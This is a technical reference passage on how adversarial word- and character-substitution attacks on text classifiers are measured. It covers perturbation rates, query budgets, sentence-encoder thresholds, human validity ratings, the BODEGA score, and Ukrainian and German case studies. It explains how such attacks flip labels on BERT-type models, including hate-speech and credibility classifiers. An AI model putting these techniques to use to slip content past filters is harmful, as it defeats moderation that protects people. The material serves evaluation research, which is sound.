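In Chinese, changing one setting of the word splitter can change the perturbation rate. The documentation of *Lingua::ZH::Jieba*, an interface to a widely used Chinese word splitter, includes a sentence about someone arriving at an office building. The default setting splits it into six words. Another setting splits it into seven because it treats the two-character name 杭研 as two words. Replacing that name would give a rate of 1/6 (16.7%) under the default setting and 2/7 (28.6%) under the other.

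TextAttack's code tries to detect the language of the text, then splits Chinese into words with Jieba and every other language at spaces. If it misidentifies the language of a short Chinese headline, it may count the whole headline as one or two words. The code also collects word characters with a Python pattern that doesn't match Hindi or Bangla vowel signs, so it probably counts the single Hindi word हिन्दी ("Hindi") as three.

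Edit distance doesn't require splitting text into words, but a character isn't the same amount of text in every language. In TextAttack's Chinese tutorial, an attack turns a headline about North Korea condemning South Korean troops into one about China condemning Japanese troops. It changes three two-character words in a 16-character headline, so the edit distance is 6/16, or 37.5%. If the splitter divides the headline into eight two-character words, the share of words changed is 3/8, also 37.5%. The two measures agree because Chinese words are short and these replacements share no characters with the originals. In Polish, the measures differ when a replacement shares a stem or ending with the original word.

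The classifier changed its label for this headline from international news to mainland Chinese politics, and the program recorded a successful attack. But a human reader might well agree with the new label. Counting successes or changed words doesn't show whether an attack changed the text's meaning, so that has to be checked separately.

### Each victim faces a different set of texts

Papers usually average the perturbation rate over successful attacks only, since a failed attack produces no adversarial example to measure. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), for example, averages both the share of words changed and the number of queries over the adversarial examples it generated. Each victim model's average therefore covers different texts, and this selection effect can reverse a comparison between models.

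Suppose two classifiers both get the same 100 texts right. Half are easy to attack and half are hard (again, the numbers are invented).

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed in the 50 easy texts | 5% | 8% |
| Words changed in the 50 hard texts | 25% | attack fails |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 50% |
| Average perturbation rate over successes | 15% | 8% |

Model D has a lower average perturbation rate than Model C, even though it is harder to fool on every text. The average covers only successful attacks, so the hard texts, where only the attack on Model C succeeded, raise Model C's average and are missing from Model D's. On the 50 texts where both attacks succeeded, the rates are 5% for Model C and 8% for Model D, which correctly reflects that Model D is harder to fool.

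Another solution is to give every victim the same altered texts. Alajmi and colleagues did this with their paraphrase attack, so all five classifiers have the same perturbation rate, 83%. Their other attacks tailored the texts to each victim. The attack that inserts Arabic vowel marks had a rate of 10% for mBERT and 28.5% for MARBERT. A shared set makes the comparison fairer but the attack weaker, because the program can't adapt its edits to each victim.

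A low perturbation rate doesn't show that an attack is weak. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on English classifiers, found only a weak correlation between how many words an attack changed and how often it succeeded. DeepWordBug, which makes character-level edits, altered about 20% of words on average but produced more successes than any other method.

Selection also affects the success rate, because the skipped texts differ between victims. In Turbal and colleagues' results for the large BERT on gender bias, the extra round of training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% and the attack success rate from 48.5% to 51.3%, while accuracy under attack stayed at 38.3%. The success rate rose because the classifier got 44 more texts per 1,000 right before the attack, but no more right after it.

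Turbal and colleagues interpret rising success rates as a loss of robustness. But these averages would look the same if attacks had succeeded just as often as before on the texts the classifier already got right, and every time on the 44 it newly got right. That is plausible, since attacks probably succeed easily on texts that a classifier barely gets right. Calculating the success rate only on texts that both versions classify correctly would help separate the two explanations.

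### Query budgets and caps on changed words

Attack success also depends on the query budget, which is the maximum number of calls to the victim model for each text. An attack that reaches this limit counts as a failure. For a greedy attack such as TextFooler, a larger budget can raise the success rate but not lower it, so a reported rate describes success at one particular budget.

In the Yelp comparison by Yoo and colleagues, particle swarm optimisation beat the greedy loop only by using about a hundred times as many queries. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for TextFooler and PWWS. However, an attack can use fewer queries without losing much success. The method in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* used at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, and its success rate was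 less than two points lower. The ranking of attacks may therefore differ between 200 queries and 20,000.

A small query budget limits attacks most on long texts. *PivotAttack* (2026) tests attacks that use only the victim's predicted label and are limited to 100 queries. Against one victim, its own method succeeded on 51.5% of the short MR film reviews but only 12.9% of Yelp reviews, which averaged 152 words in Jin and colleagues' sample. On a review of that length, TextFooler would use all 100 queries to rank the words before trying any replacement. PivotAttack searches differently, and the classifiers may differ in robustness, but length probably explains part of the gap.

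The budget also lowers the perturbation rate. PivotAttack's successful attacks on Yelp changed only 1.6% of the text, or two to three words in a review of average length. Attacks on reviews that needed more changes were more likely to exhaust the budget and be left out of the average.

Some query budgets have almost no effect. Formento and colleagues allow 50 queries per word, or 1,000 for a 20-word review, while a greedy search with 50 candidates per word needs at most 1,021. Their cap on changed words, 30% of each text, is more likely to limit the attack. They leave perturbation rates and query counts out of their tables because, they say, these settings are constant, but the averages can still vary under fixed limits.

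The same percentage cap can allow different perturbation rates in different texts, because TextAttack's *max words perturbed* constraint converts the percentage to a number of words and rounds up. With a 30% cap, the seven-word English review above allows three changes (42.9%), and its six-word Polish translation allows two (33.3%). A 10% cap allows one change in either. Replacing *film* with *produkcja* in the Polish review requires four changes to keep the sentence grammatical, which would exceed the 30% cap, but the ungrammatical version with one change would pass.

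Suppose one study caps changes at 10% of words and reports a success rate of 30%, while another caps them at 30% and reports 50%. The first classifier's rate under the looser cap could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, so these results don't show which classifier is more robust. Results under different caps can show this only if the same greedy attack on the same texts succeeds less often under the looser cap, because the classifier with the lower rate would also have done better under the tighter one. Studies in different languages rarely share their texts, so this condition is seldom met.

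### What a study needs to report

A reader can compare two sets of scores only if both studies give at least the following:

- The numbers of successful, failed and skipped texts for every victim and attack. All four scores follow from these, whatever the authors call them.
- The definition of perturbation rate, including the divisor, the program that split the text into words, and whether the average covers successful attacks only.
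- The query budget, the cap on changed words, the number of candidates per word and the similarity threshold, along with the average number of queries.
- The outcome for each text, or at least the success rate on texts that all the victims classified correctly.

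## Measuring whether the meaning is preserved

To check whether a text keeps its meaning, many attack programs use a sentence encoder to filter replacements during the search, and many studies use one again to score the finished texts.

### Cosine and angular similarity

The developers of a sentence encoder train it so that sentences with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. These vectors are typically a few hundred numbers long. TextFooler and BAE use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a Google model for English. The usual way to compare two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

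cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2), the sum is 8 and the lengths are √10 and √8, so the cosine is 0.894. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors), and −1 for opposite vectors.

Some programs use angular similarity instead:

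angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π

The arccos function converts the cosine to an angle in radians. The two vectors above are 26.6° apart, so their angular similarity is 0.852. Orthogonal vectors score 0.5, because a right angle is half of π. An angular similarity of 0.5 therefore means that two texts are unrelated.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the minimum cosine similarity that three of the attacks accept in their TextAttack implementations. TextAttack's default for USE is an angular similarity of 0.8. The table converts these thresholds and a few other values.

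| Cosine | Angle | Angular similarity | Threshold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0° | 1.000 | |
| 0.980 | 11.5° | 0.936 | |
| 0.936 | 20.6° | 0.886 | BAE |
| 0.878 | 28.6° | 0.841 | TextFooler |
| 0.809 | 36.0° | 0.800 | TextAttack's default |
| 0.500 | 60.0° | 0.667 | |
| 0.200 | 78.5° | 0.564 | BERT-Attack |
| 0.000 | 90.0° | 0.500 | |

A similarity threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which similarity measure it applies to. BAE's threshold of 0.936 is a cosine similarity, which allows an angle of up to 20.6° between embeddings, while the same threshold on angular similarity would allow only 11.5°.

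### TextFooler's scaling error and its drift

The original TextFooler program mistakenly left out the division by π when computing angular similarity, according to a comment in TextAttack's source code. It computed 1 minus the angle and required a result of at least 0.5, so it accepted texts whose vectors were up to 0.5 radians (28.6°) apart. The correct angular threshold is 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841. Anyone who copies 0.5 into a correctly scaled program will accept even texts whose vectors are orthogonal.

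The same error may affect the similarity scores in the TextFooler paper. Jin and colleagues describe their score as a cosine and report an average of 0.57 for the attack on BERT with AG's News. If the faulty formula produced that average, the actual cosine was about 0.91.

TextAttack's version of the check is also weaker than you would expect from its threshold, because it compares windows of 15 words and skips texts shorter than that. It wouldn't check the nine-word review from the worked example, so "goofy" would have stayed among the candidates for "clumsy".

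Comparing each new version with the previous one also lets the text drift from the original. Three swaps of up to 28.6° each could in principle move the vector 86° from where it started, making it nearly orthogonal. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 85.0% of AG's News texts and 90.5% of Yelp reviews. Removing the sentence-encoder check raised these rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%. Keeping the check at the same threshold but comparing each new version with the original text cut them to 25.0% and 49.2%.

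### Encoders for other languages

For other languages, researchers commonly replace the English encoder with one of three multilingual encoders, which differ in how they were trained and which languages they cover.

| Encoder | Training | Languages | Not covered, among the languages in this reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual USE | question answering, translation and entailment | 16 | Ukrainian, Czech, Bangla, Hindi, Tibetan |
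| Multilingual SBERT | imitation of an English encoder, using translated sentences | over 50 | Bangla, Tibetan |
| LaBSE | matching sentences to their translations | 109 | none |

SBERT (Sentence-BERT) is a BERT model fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors that can be compared. The multilingual version is trained to map both an English sentence and its translation to the English encoder's vector for the English sentence. Several models go by this name and their scores differ, so a study needs to say which one it used. LaBSE covers the most languages, but it was trained to pick the correct translation from among incorrect ones, so it is better suited to finding equivalent sentences than to grading how much two sentences in the same language differ.

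A similarity threshold chosen for one encoder doesn't carry over to another, so researchers who change the encoder need a new threshold. They can have native speakers rate a sample of altered texts and set the threshold at the similarity score where raters start to accept that the meaning is preserved. Some studies have collected human ratings in Ukrainian and Chinese or compared similarity measures in Polish and Czech.

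### Negation and sentiment words

Sentence encoders often give high similarity scores to pairs such as "The film was good" and "The film was not good", which share a topic and nearly all their words. This happens because topic separates most related sentences from unrelated ones in the training data, while negation rarely does. Replacing a word with its antonym causes the same problem. In a long review, changing one word also has little effect on the vector for the whole text.

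*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) cites a correlation of 0.782 between USE's scores and human ratings on a standard set of English sentence pairs (1 would be perfect). A correlation of that size allows many errors on individual pairs, and an attack that tries dozens of candidates per word is likely to hit some of them. A measure that works well on ordinary sentences can therefore be much less reliable on adversarial ones.

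BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the attacks in the first table, but raters in Hauser and colleagues' study scored its replacements lowest for preserving meaning.

Overlap measures, which count shared characters or word sequences, do even worse on negation. With normalised edit distance, adding "not" to "The film was good" takes four character insertions, for a similarity of 1 − 4/21, or 0.81. Replacing "film" with "picture" takes six edits, for a similarity of 1 − 6/20, or 0.70. The sentence with the opposite meaning is therefore rated closer to the original than the one with a synonym.

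Entailment models address negation directly. They label a pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neither. If the original and altered texts entail each other, they mean roughly the same, while an added "not" should produce a contradiction. But these models are often fine-tuned encoders too, with the same weaknesses. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 94.5% and 95.1% of texts in two English entailment datasets. Labelled data is also scarce in other languages. XNLI covers Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, but not Ukrainian, Polish, Czech, Bangla or Tibetan.

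Human judgement is the standard for all these measures, but people's answers depend on the question. Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether the altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. Judges also disagreed. Ten people rated each pair, and on average only about five chose the most common answer.

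### The objection that most attacks are invalid

Attack success rates overstate how fragile classifiers are if many of the altered texts that fool them no longer mean what the originals meant. Morris and colleagues tested this by tightening TextFooler's constraints without changing its search method. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and replacement words from 0.5 to 0.9, and between those of the original and altered texts to 0.98. They also added LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, to reject replacements that introduced errors. They attacked only fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

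| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Another table in the paper gives TextFooler's original success on MR as 91.1%. The word threshold caused most of the fall. Removing it raised success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. This is a problem for languages without counter-fitted vectors, because they lack the constraint that had the largest effect. The grammar check would probably matter more in Polish or Ukrainian than it did in English.

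Hauser and colleagues made the more drastic claim that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. This figure is an estimate, since nobody rated the complete texts. Crowd workers saw 100 individual replacements from each of four attacks, in fragments of about 11 words, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. An average of 5 means "Somewhat Agree". The calculation then treats an attack as valid only if every replacement in it reaches that level:

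P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of acceptable replacements. For TextFooler *q* was 24%, so an attack that changed two words had a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changed three had 1.4%. Averaging over the actual numbers of changes gave about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

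The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is still optimistic, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes than one. The estimate could also be too low, because if acceptable replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts will have no bad ones. But even in the extreme case where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, and every text has the same number of them, only 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, instead of 4%.

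They also found that the replacements tend to be rare words. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 19 times. Some of the measured fragility may therefore come from rare vocabulary, which is a real weakness but a different one from misclassifying text when ordinary synonyms are swapped in.

### How far the replies go

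One reply is that an adversarial example has to keep only its label, not its whole meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about English reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants correctly identified the sentiment of 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Four of these attacks also appear in Hauser and colleagues' study.

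| Attack | Average meaning rating, 1 to 7 | Replacements rated above 5 | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 55.4% |

The first two columns of figures come from Hauser and colleagues and the last from Dyrmishi and colleagues. The attacks rank in the same order in all three columns, which makes both sets of results more believable. The levels differ greatly because the two studies measured different things. Judged by meaning, hardly any of TextFooler's attacks are valid, but judged by label, its texts are almost as good as unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from the originals for TextFooler and three other attacks. (The tick marks in their results table seem to be reversed for the individual attacks, but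 the percentages fit the text.) BAE does badly by both standards, and its 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels.

An altered text can keep its label and still look abnormal. Survey participants marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. This matters for a phishing email that has to seem genuine, but much less for an insult that only has to get past a filter. The survey also covered only sentiment, where a review usually contains several clues to the right answer, whereas a fact-checking label can depend on a single digit.

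People can also find valid adversarial examples themselves, so the weakness is real even if automatic attacks exaggerate its size. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which crowd workers changed words in a text and immediately saw how a sentiment classifier responded. The workers produced a substantial number of adversarial examples with meaning-preserving substitutions. They needed far fewer attempts than the best algorithms, though their texts were no more natural.

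Some earlier human checks were also favourable. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) found that people classified altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Both researchers later co-authored the paper with Hauser that rejects most attacks, but the two results are compatible because a long review can keep its sentiment after several bad replacements. Meng and Wattenhofer suspect that the length of IMDB reviews made it hard for workers to tell whether two texts were identical, so favourable similarity ratings on long texts may partly reflect inattention.

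Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds Morris and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.98, are so strict that they exclude many replacements that human raters accepted. The 10.6% success rate under those constraints is therefore probably too low, just as the 86.6% rate is too high.

### Counting only approved examples

If human judges check the successful attacks, the success rate can be corrected by multiplication:

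approved success rate = attack success rate × share of successes that judges approve

Consider two classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 texts correctly (the numbers are invented).

| | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by the attack | 720 | 540 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Share that judges approve | 30% | 50% |
| Approved successes | 216 | 270 |
| Approved success rate | 24% | 30% |
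| Accuracy under attack, all successes | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, approved only | 68.4% | 63.0% |

E looks more fragile than F before the check but less fragile after it. But a small sample of judged texts can't settle such a comparison. If judges read 100 of E's 720 texts and approve 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, which puts the approved success rate between 17% and 31%.

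The corrected rate is also a lower limit, because an attack program stops at the first altered text that changes the label and passes the program's own filters. If judges reject that text, a longer search might still have found one they would approve.

### The BODEGA score

Most studies fix a similarity threshold and then measure success. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, argue that no threshold can guarantee an unchanged label across different tasks. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four English tasks: detecting biased news, propaganda and rumours, and checking facts. It gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

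BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

The score is the product of confusion, semantic similarity and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the classifier's prediction changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that compares sentences. Its training data included contradictions, so it should handle negation better than an ordinary sentence encoder. For longer texts, the program pairs up sentences and averages the pairs' scores. Character similarity is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance. A changed prediction with similarities of 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.76, and a failed attack scores 0.

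The final score is the average over all test texts, so a high score means a strong attack and a fragile classifier. The average confusion value differs slightly from the attack success rate defined earlier. In the untargeted version, it is taken over all texts and also counts wrong predictions that the attack turned into right ones. The targeted version uses only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly identified.

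Different combinations of the three parts can produce nearly the same BODEGA score. On biased news, a genetic-algorithm attack scored 0.38 and BAE scored 0.36, averaged over four victim models. The genetic attack changed 81% of predictions with a semantic similarity of 0.48, while BAE changed 60% with a similarity of 0.61. A reader who cares about meaning would prefer BAE's results, so papers need to report the three parts alongside the total. In *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, He, Song and Massey (2024) tried to preserve meaning better by replacing many of RoBERTa's proposed candidates with words from a vector table, but their gains in BODEGA score on propaganda and fact-checking came mainly from more changed predictions.

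To compare the score with human judgement, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each task that BERT-Attack produced against an older type of network. They judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning well enough for the label to remain correct. Five of the fact-checking examples and eight of the rumour examples failed, while none of the propaganda examples did. One failed example changed the year in a claim about a film from 1986 to 1987, which made a true statement false. Since these were the highest-scoring examples, the share of all successful attacks that preserve the meaning is probably lower.

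*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger human evaluation, covering 600 successful attacks on a fact-checking classifier, 100 from each of six teams in a shared task. The page for the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 texts that preserve the meaning, 246 that change it and 116 that make no sense. These add up to 680, not 600, but on either total about half preserve the meaning. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

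The team with the lowest BODEGA score was ranked high by human judges for preserving content. It had replaced characters with lookalikes, such as the letter l with the digit 1, which readers hardly notice. Its low BODEGA score may partly reflect how seldom its attacks succeeded.

Character similarity, like the perturbation rate, gives better scores to attacks that ignore grammatical agreement. In the earlier Polish review, replacing *film* with *produkcja* scores 0.70 if the verb and adjectives stay the same, and 0.61 if they change to agree with the new noun. The grammatical version would need a semantic similarity about 14% higher to get the same overall score.

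## Ukrainian, Polish, Czech and German

Ukrainian, Polish, Czech and German all have grammatical gender and case, so the form of a word depends on the words around it. A word-level attack therefore needs replacement words with both the right meaning and the right form. A German study from 2022 checked part of speech and the similarity of the texts, but not inflection. A Ukrainian study from 2025 generated the right forms, and most of its bad replacements had the wrong meaning rather than the wrong ending.

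### Fitting a synonym into its sentence

In one review from the Ukrainian study, the attack replaced *якісний* ("high-quality"), which described a suit, with *тривкий* ("durable"). The swap is grammatical because "suit" is masculine and nominative, so the adjective takes the form listed in dictionaries, but adjectives in other phrases need different endings.

| Phrase | Meaning | Form of *тривкий* that fits |
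|---|---|---|
| *якісний костюм* | a high-quality suit | *тривкий* |
| *якісна куртка* | a high-quality jacket | *тривка* |
| *з якісною курткою* | with a high-quality jacket | *тривкою* |
| *без якісних рукавиць* | without high-quality mittens | *тривких* |

An attack that always inserted the dictionary form would break the grammar in three of these four phrases. Wrong endings alone can mislead a model. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) attacks English models by changing only the inflection of words, and finds that fine-tuning on such texts makes the models much more robust to them.

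The source of the candidates determines how much work the inflected forms require. A synonym dictionary lists one form per word, so the program has to generate the others. A table of word vectors usually has a separate entry for each form, and the nearest neighbours of *якісною* may include other forms of the same adjective or synonyms with the wrong ending. A masked language model tends to propose a form that fits, but many of the longer forms are not single tokens in its vocabulary.

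A program can generate the form with a morphological analyser such as pymorphy2. The analyser identifies *якісною* as feminine, singular and instrumental, then produces the same form of *тривкий*. The program can still produce the wrong form when the original word has several readings. *Команди* can mean "teams" or "of the team", and a synonym may have different forms for the two. Re-inflecting only the replacement is also not enough when the new noun has a different gender, as with *film* and *produkcja* in the earlier Polish review.

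### An early German test

Khan, Shahid and Singh fine-tuned GBERT, a German BERT, on two datasets of abusive online comments in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (2022). Accuracy before the attacks was 84% on HASOC 2019 and 69% on GermEval 2021. Their attacks ranked words by the classifier's internal attention scores, which requires white-box access. The word-level attack took its candidate replacements from a masked language model.

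| Attack success rate | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level, no checks | 8.49% | 60.3% |
| Word-level, with checks | 4.03% | 49.8% |
| Character-level | 73.1% | 93.5% |

The checks required the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.9363 between the original and altered texts, but neither directly tested inflection. *Guter* ("good", masculine) and *gutes* (neuter) are both adjectives, so replacing one with the other would pass the part-of-speech check. Khan and colleagues report no human ratings, so it isn't clear how many of the successful attacks were valid.

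They conclude that BERT-type classifiers are more vulnerable to character-level attacks than to word-level ones. The character-level attack didn't have to pass the two checks, but it also succeeded far more often than the unchecked word-level attack, so the conclusion holds for these attacks. A defence that replaced unfamiliar words with similarly spelled words from the training data reduced the character-level attack's success rate to 9.5% and 5.3%. The same encoder and the same checked attack gave success rates of 4% on one dataset and 50% on the other, so one dataset is a poor guide to the robustness of German classifiers in general.

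### Rebuilding two attacks for Ukrainian

Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. They fine-tuned three encoders on each of three datasets, producing nine victim models. The encoders were Ukr-RoBERTa, which was pretrained on Ukrainian; XLM-R base; and a multilingual SBERT, used here as a classifier rather than to measure similarity.

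| Dataset | Task | Texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA Reviews | rating from 1 to 5 stars | 15,000 | 25.1 |
| UA News | topic of a headline, five choices | 150,000 | 10.7 |
| UNLP 2025 | whether a Telegram post is manipulative | 3,800 | 82.6 |

About 71% of the reviews have five stars, so always answering "5" would score about 71%. The fine-tuned classifiers scored only 76% to 78%. The news topics are balanced, and about 67% of the Telegram posts are manipulative. The test set was a tenth of each dataset, which is only about 380 posts for UNLP 2025.

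No counter-fitted word vectors exist for Ukrainian, so Mudryi and Ignatenko needed another source of synonyms for TextFooler. They first tried ordinary vectors, but the 15 nearest neighbours of *хороший* ("good") included *нехороший* ("not good") and *поганий* ("bad"). They then used an online synonym dictionary, removing antonyms and badly formatted entries, adding some synonyms by hand and reviewing part of the result. The final dictionary has 15,000 entries, with a median of 16 synonyms per word and an average of 29. The attack uses at most 200 synonyms per word, and pymorphy2 inflects each one to match the word it replaces.

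To check that meaning was preserved, Mudryi and Ignatenko used a multilingual sentence encoder and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to 45.6° between the sentence vectors, compared with 28.6° in the original TextFooler program. Angles from different encoders aren't directly comparable, but they don't describe testing their threshold against human ratings, and the ratings they collected later suggest it was too lenient.

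BERT-Attack took its candidates from the large version of XLM-R. The original attack combines word pieces when the target word has several, but this rarely produced valid words in Ukrainian, so this step was turned off. Every candidate is therefore a single token from a vocabulary that Ukrainian shares with about a hundred other languages. The attack doesn't re-inflect candidates, so it relies on the language model to propose a suitable form. pymorphy2 is used only to remove candidates that are other forms of the original word.

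Each of BERT-Attack's candidates must also have a cosine similarity above 0.33 to the original word in the ordinary word vectors, and the language model must give it a probability above 0.04. The program retrieves 128 candidates per word, but at most 24 can exceed 0.04 because probabilities add up to 1. The attack stops once it has replaced more than 40% of the words.

As a baseline, they also replaced just one word per text. The program took the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data, tried every dictionary synonym of each one that appeared in a text, and kept the replacement that did the most damage.

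### Accuracy drops on the Ukrainian datasets

All the drops below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean accuracy | One word | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA Reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.28% | 12.63 | 40.27 | 12.97 |
| UA Reviews | XLM-R | 77.91% | 9.08 | 28.18 | 10.64 |
| UA Reviews | SBERT | 77.58% | 10.56 | 27.88 | 12.79 |
| UA News | Ukr-RoBERTa | 98.83% or 88.55% | 2.69 | 15.38 | 19.89 |
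| UA News | XLM-R | 93.52% | 5.74 | 10.57 | 24.42 |
| UA News | SBERT | 93.46% | 5.22 | 10.79 | 27.03 |
| UNLP 2025 | Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.41% | 5.32 | 33.76 | 23.03 |
| UNLP 2025 | XLM-R | 80.10% | 2.83 | 32.72 | 18.58 |
| UNLP 2025 | SBERT | 81.67% | 7.11 | 36.64 | 24.60 |

The largest drop, for Ukr-RoBERTa on reviews, took accuracy from 76.28% to 36.01%. This implies an attack success rate of 52.8%.

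Ukr-RoBERTa's clean accuracy on news is 98.83% in the table of clean results and in the BERT-Attack table, but 88.55% in the TextFooler table. The drop in each attack table is correct for the clean accuracy given there, so this isn't a simple misprint. If 98.83% is right, the TextFooler drop should be 25.66 points instead of 15.38. If 88.55% is right, the BERT-Attack drop should be 9.61 points instead of 19.89. Either way, Ukr-RoBERTa has the largest drop of the three models under TextFooler and the smallest under BERT-Attack.

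XLM-R had the smallest average drop in accuracy under both full attacks, at 23.8 points for TextFooler and 17.9 for BERT-Attack. Mudryi and Ignatenko write that it was consistently the most resilient model under both attacks and on all three datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. SBERT lost slightly less accuracy under TextFooler on reviews, and Ukr-RoBERTa lost less under BERT-Attack on news. With one-word replacements, XLM-R had the largest drop of the three models on news. Ukr-RoBERTa's average drop under BERT-Attack is 18.6 points, but it would be 15.2, less than XLM-R's, if its clean accuracy on news were 88.55%.

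Some of the differences between models are tiny. On the Telegram posts, accuracy under TextFooler was 47.65% for Ukr-RoBERTa and 47.38% for XLM-R, a difference of one post. Mudryi and Ignatenko suggest that XLM-R benefits from multilingual pretraining and a byte-level vocabulary, but its vocabulary isn't byte-level.

The two attacks also searched very different numbers of replacements. The ranges below cover the three victim models. The perturbation rate is the share of words changed.

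| Dataset | TextFooler, words changed | Queries | BERT-Attack, words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA Reviews | 13.0–15.8% | 113–127 | 3.7–4.5% | 30–32 |
| UA News | 18.9–19.9% | 51–52 | 13.9–15.7% | 17–18 |
| UNLP 2025 | 10.0–11.6% | 331–343 | 4.9–8.1% | 102–109 |

Ranking takes about one query per word. On an average headline, that leaves roughly 40 queries for TextFooler's candidates and only about five for BERT-Attack's. On an average 25-word review, BERT-Attack again tried about five candidates. The small drops it caused on reviews may therefore reflect the filters more than the classifiers.

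BERT-Attack caused a larger average drop on headlines than TextFooler (23.8 points compared with 12.2), despite trying so few candidates. The sentence-similarity check, which only TextFooler used, probably explains part of the difference. Replacing one word in a short headline can change the sentence vector a lot, so the check would reject more replacements there than in longer texts. Mudryi and Ignatenko call the news dataset both the hardest hit by BERT-Attack and the most robust, but it was the most robust only against the other two attacks.

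They also give a limit of 200 queries per text, but TextFooler averaged more than 330 on the Telegram posts. Either the limit didn't apply to these runs or the program counted queries differently.

### Right endings, wrong meanings

Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed 100 altered texts for each combination of attack and dataset, 900 in total. They marked a replacement as good if it preserved both the grammatical form and the meaning of the original word.

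| Attack | Dataset | Good | Wrong meaning | Wrong grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | UA Reviews | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| One word | UA News | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| One word | UNLP 2025 | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| TextFooler | UA Reviews | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| TextFooler | UA News | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| TextFooler | UNLP 2025 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| BERT-Attack | UA Reviews | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | UA News | 36% | 61% | 3% |
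| BERT-Attack | UNLP 2025 | 42% | 58% | 0% |

TextFooler produced 38% to 51% good replacements and BERT-Attack 36% to 42%, with TextFooler doing better on two of the three datasets. Over all 300 texts per attack, TextFooler had 127 good replacements and BERT-Attack had 118, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BERT-Attack makes fewer grammatical errors, and the paper describes it as having the highest overall quality.

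Re-inflection seems to have worked fairly well, since grammar was the main fault in only 5% to 9% of TextFooler's replacements. Choosing the right sense of a word was much harder. In a headline about Formula 1 teams, TextFooler replaced *команди* ("teams") with *повеління* ("commands"), because *команда* can also mean an order. In a review of a set of pens and pencils, it changed "Everything smells nice" to "Everything will stink", which has the opposite meaning and the wrong tense.

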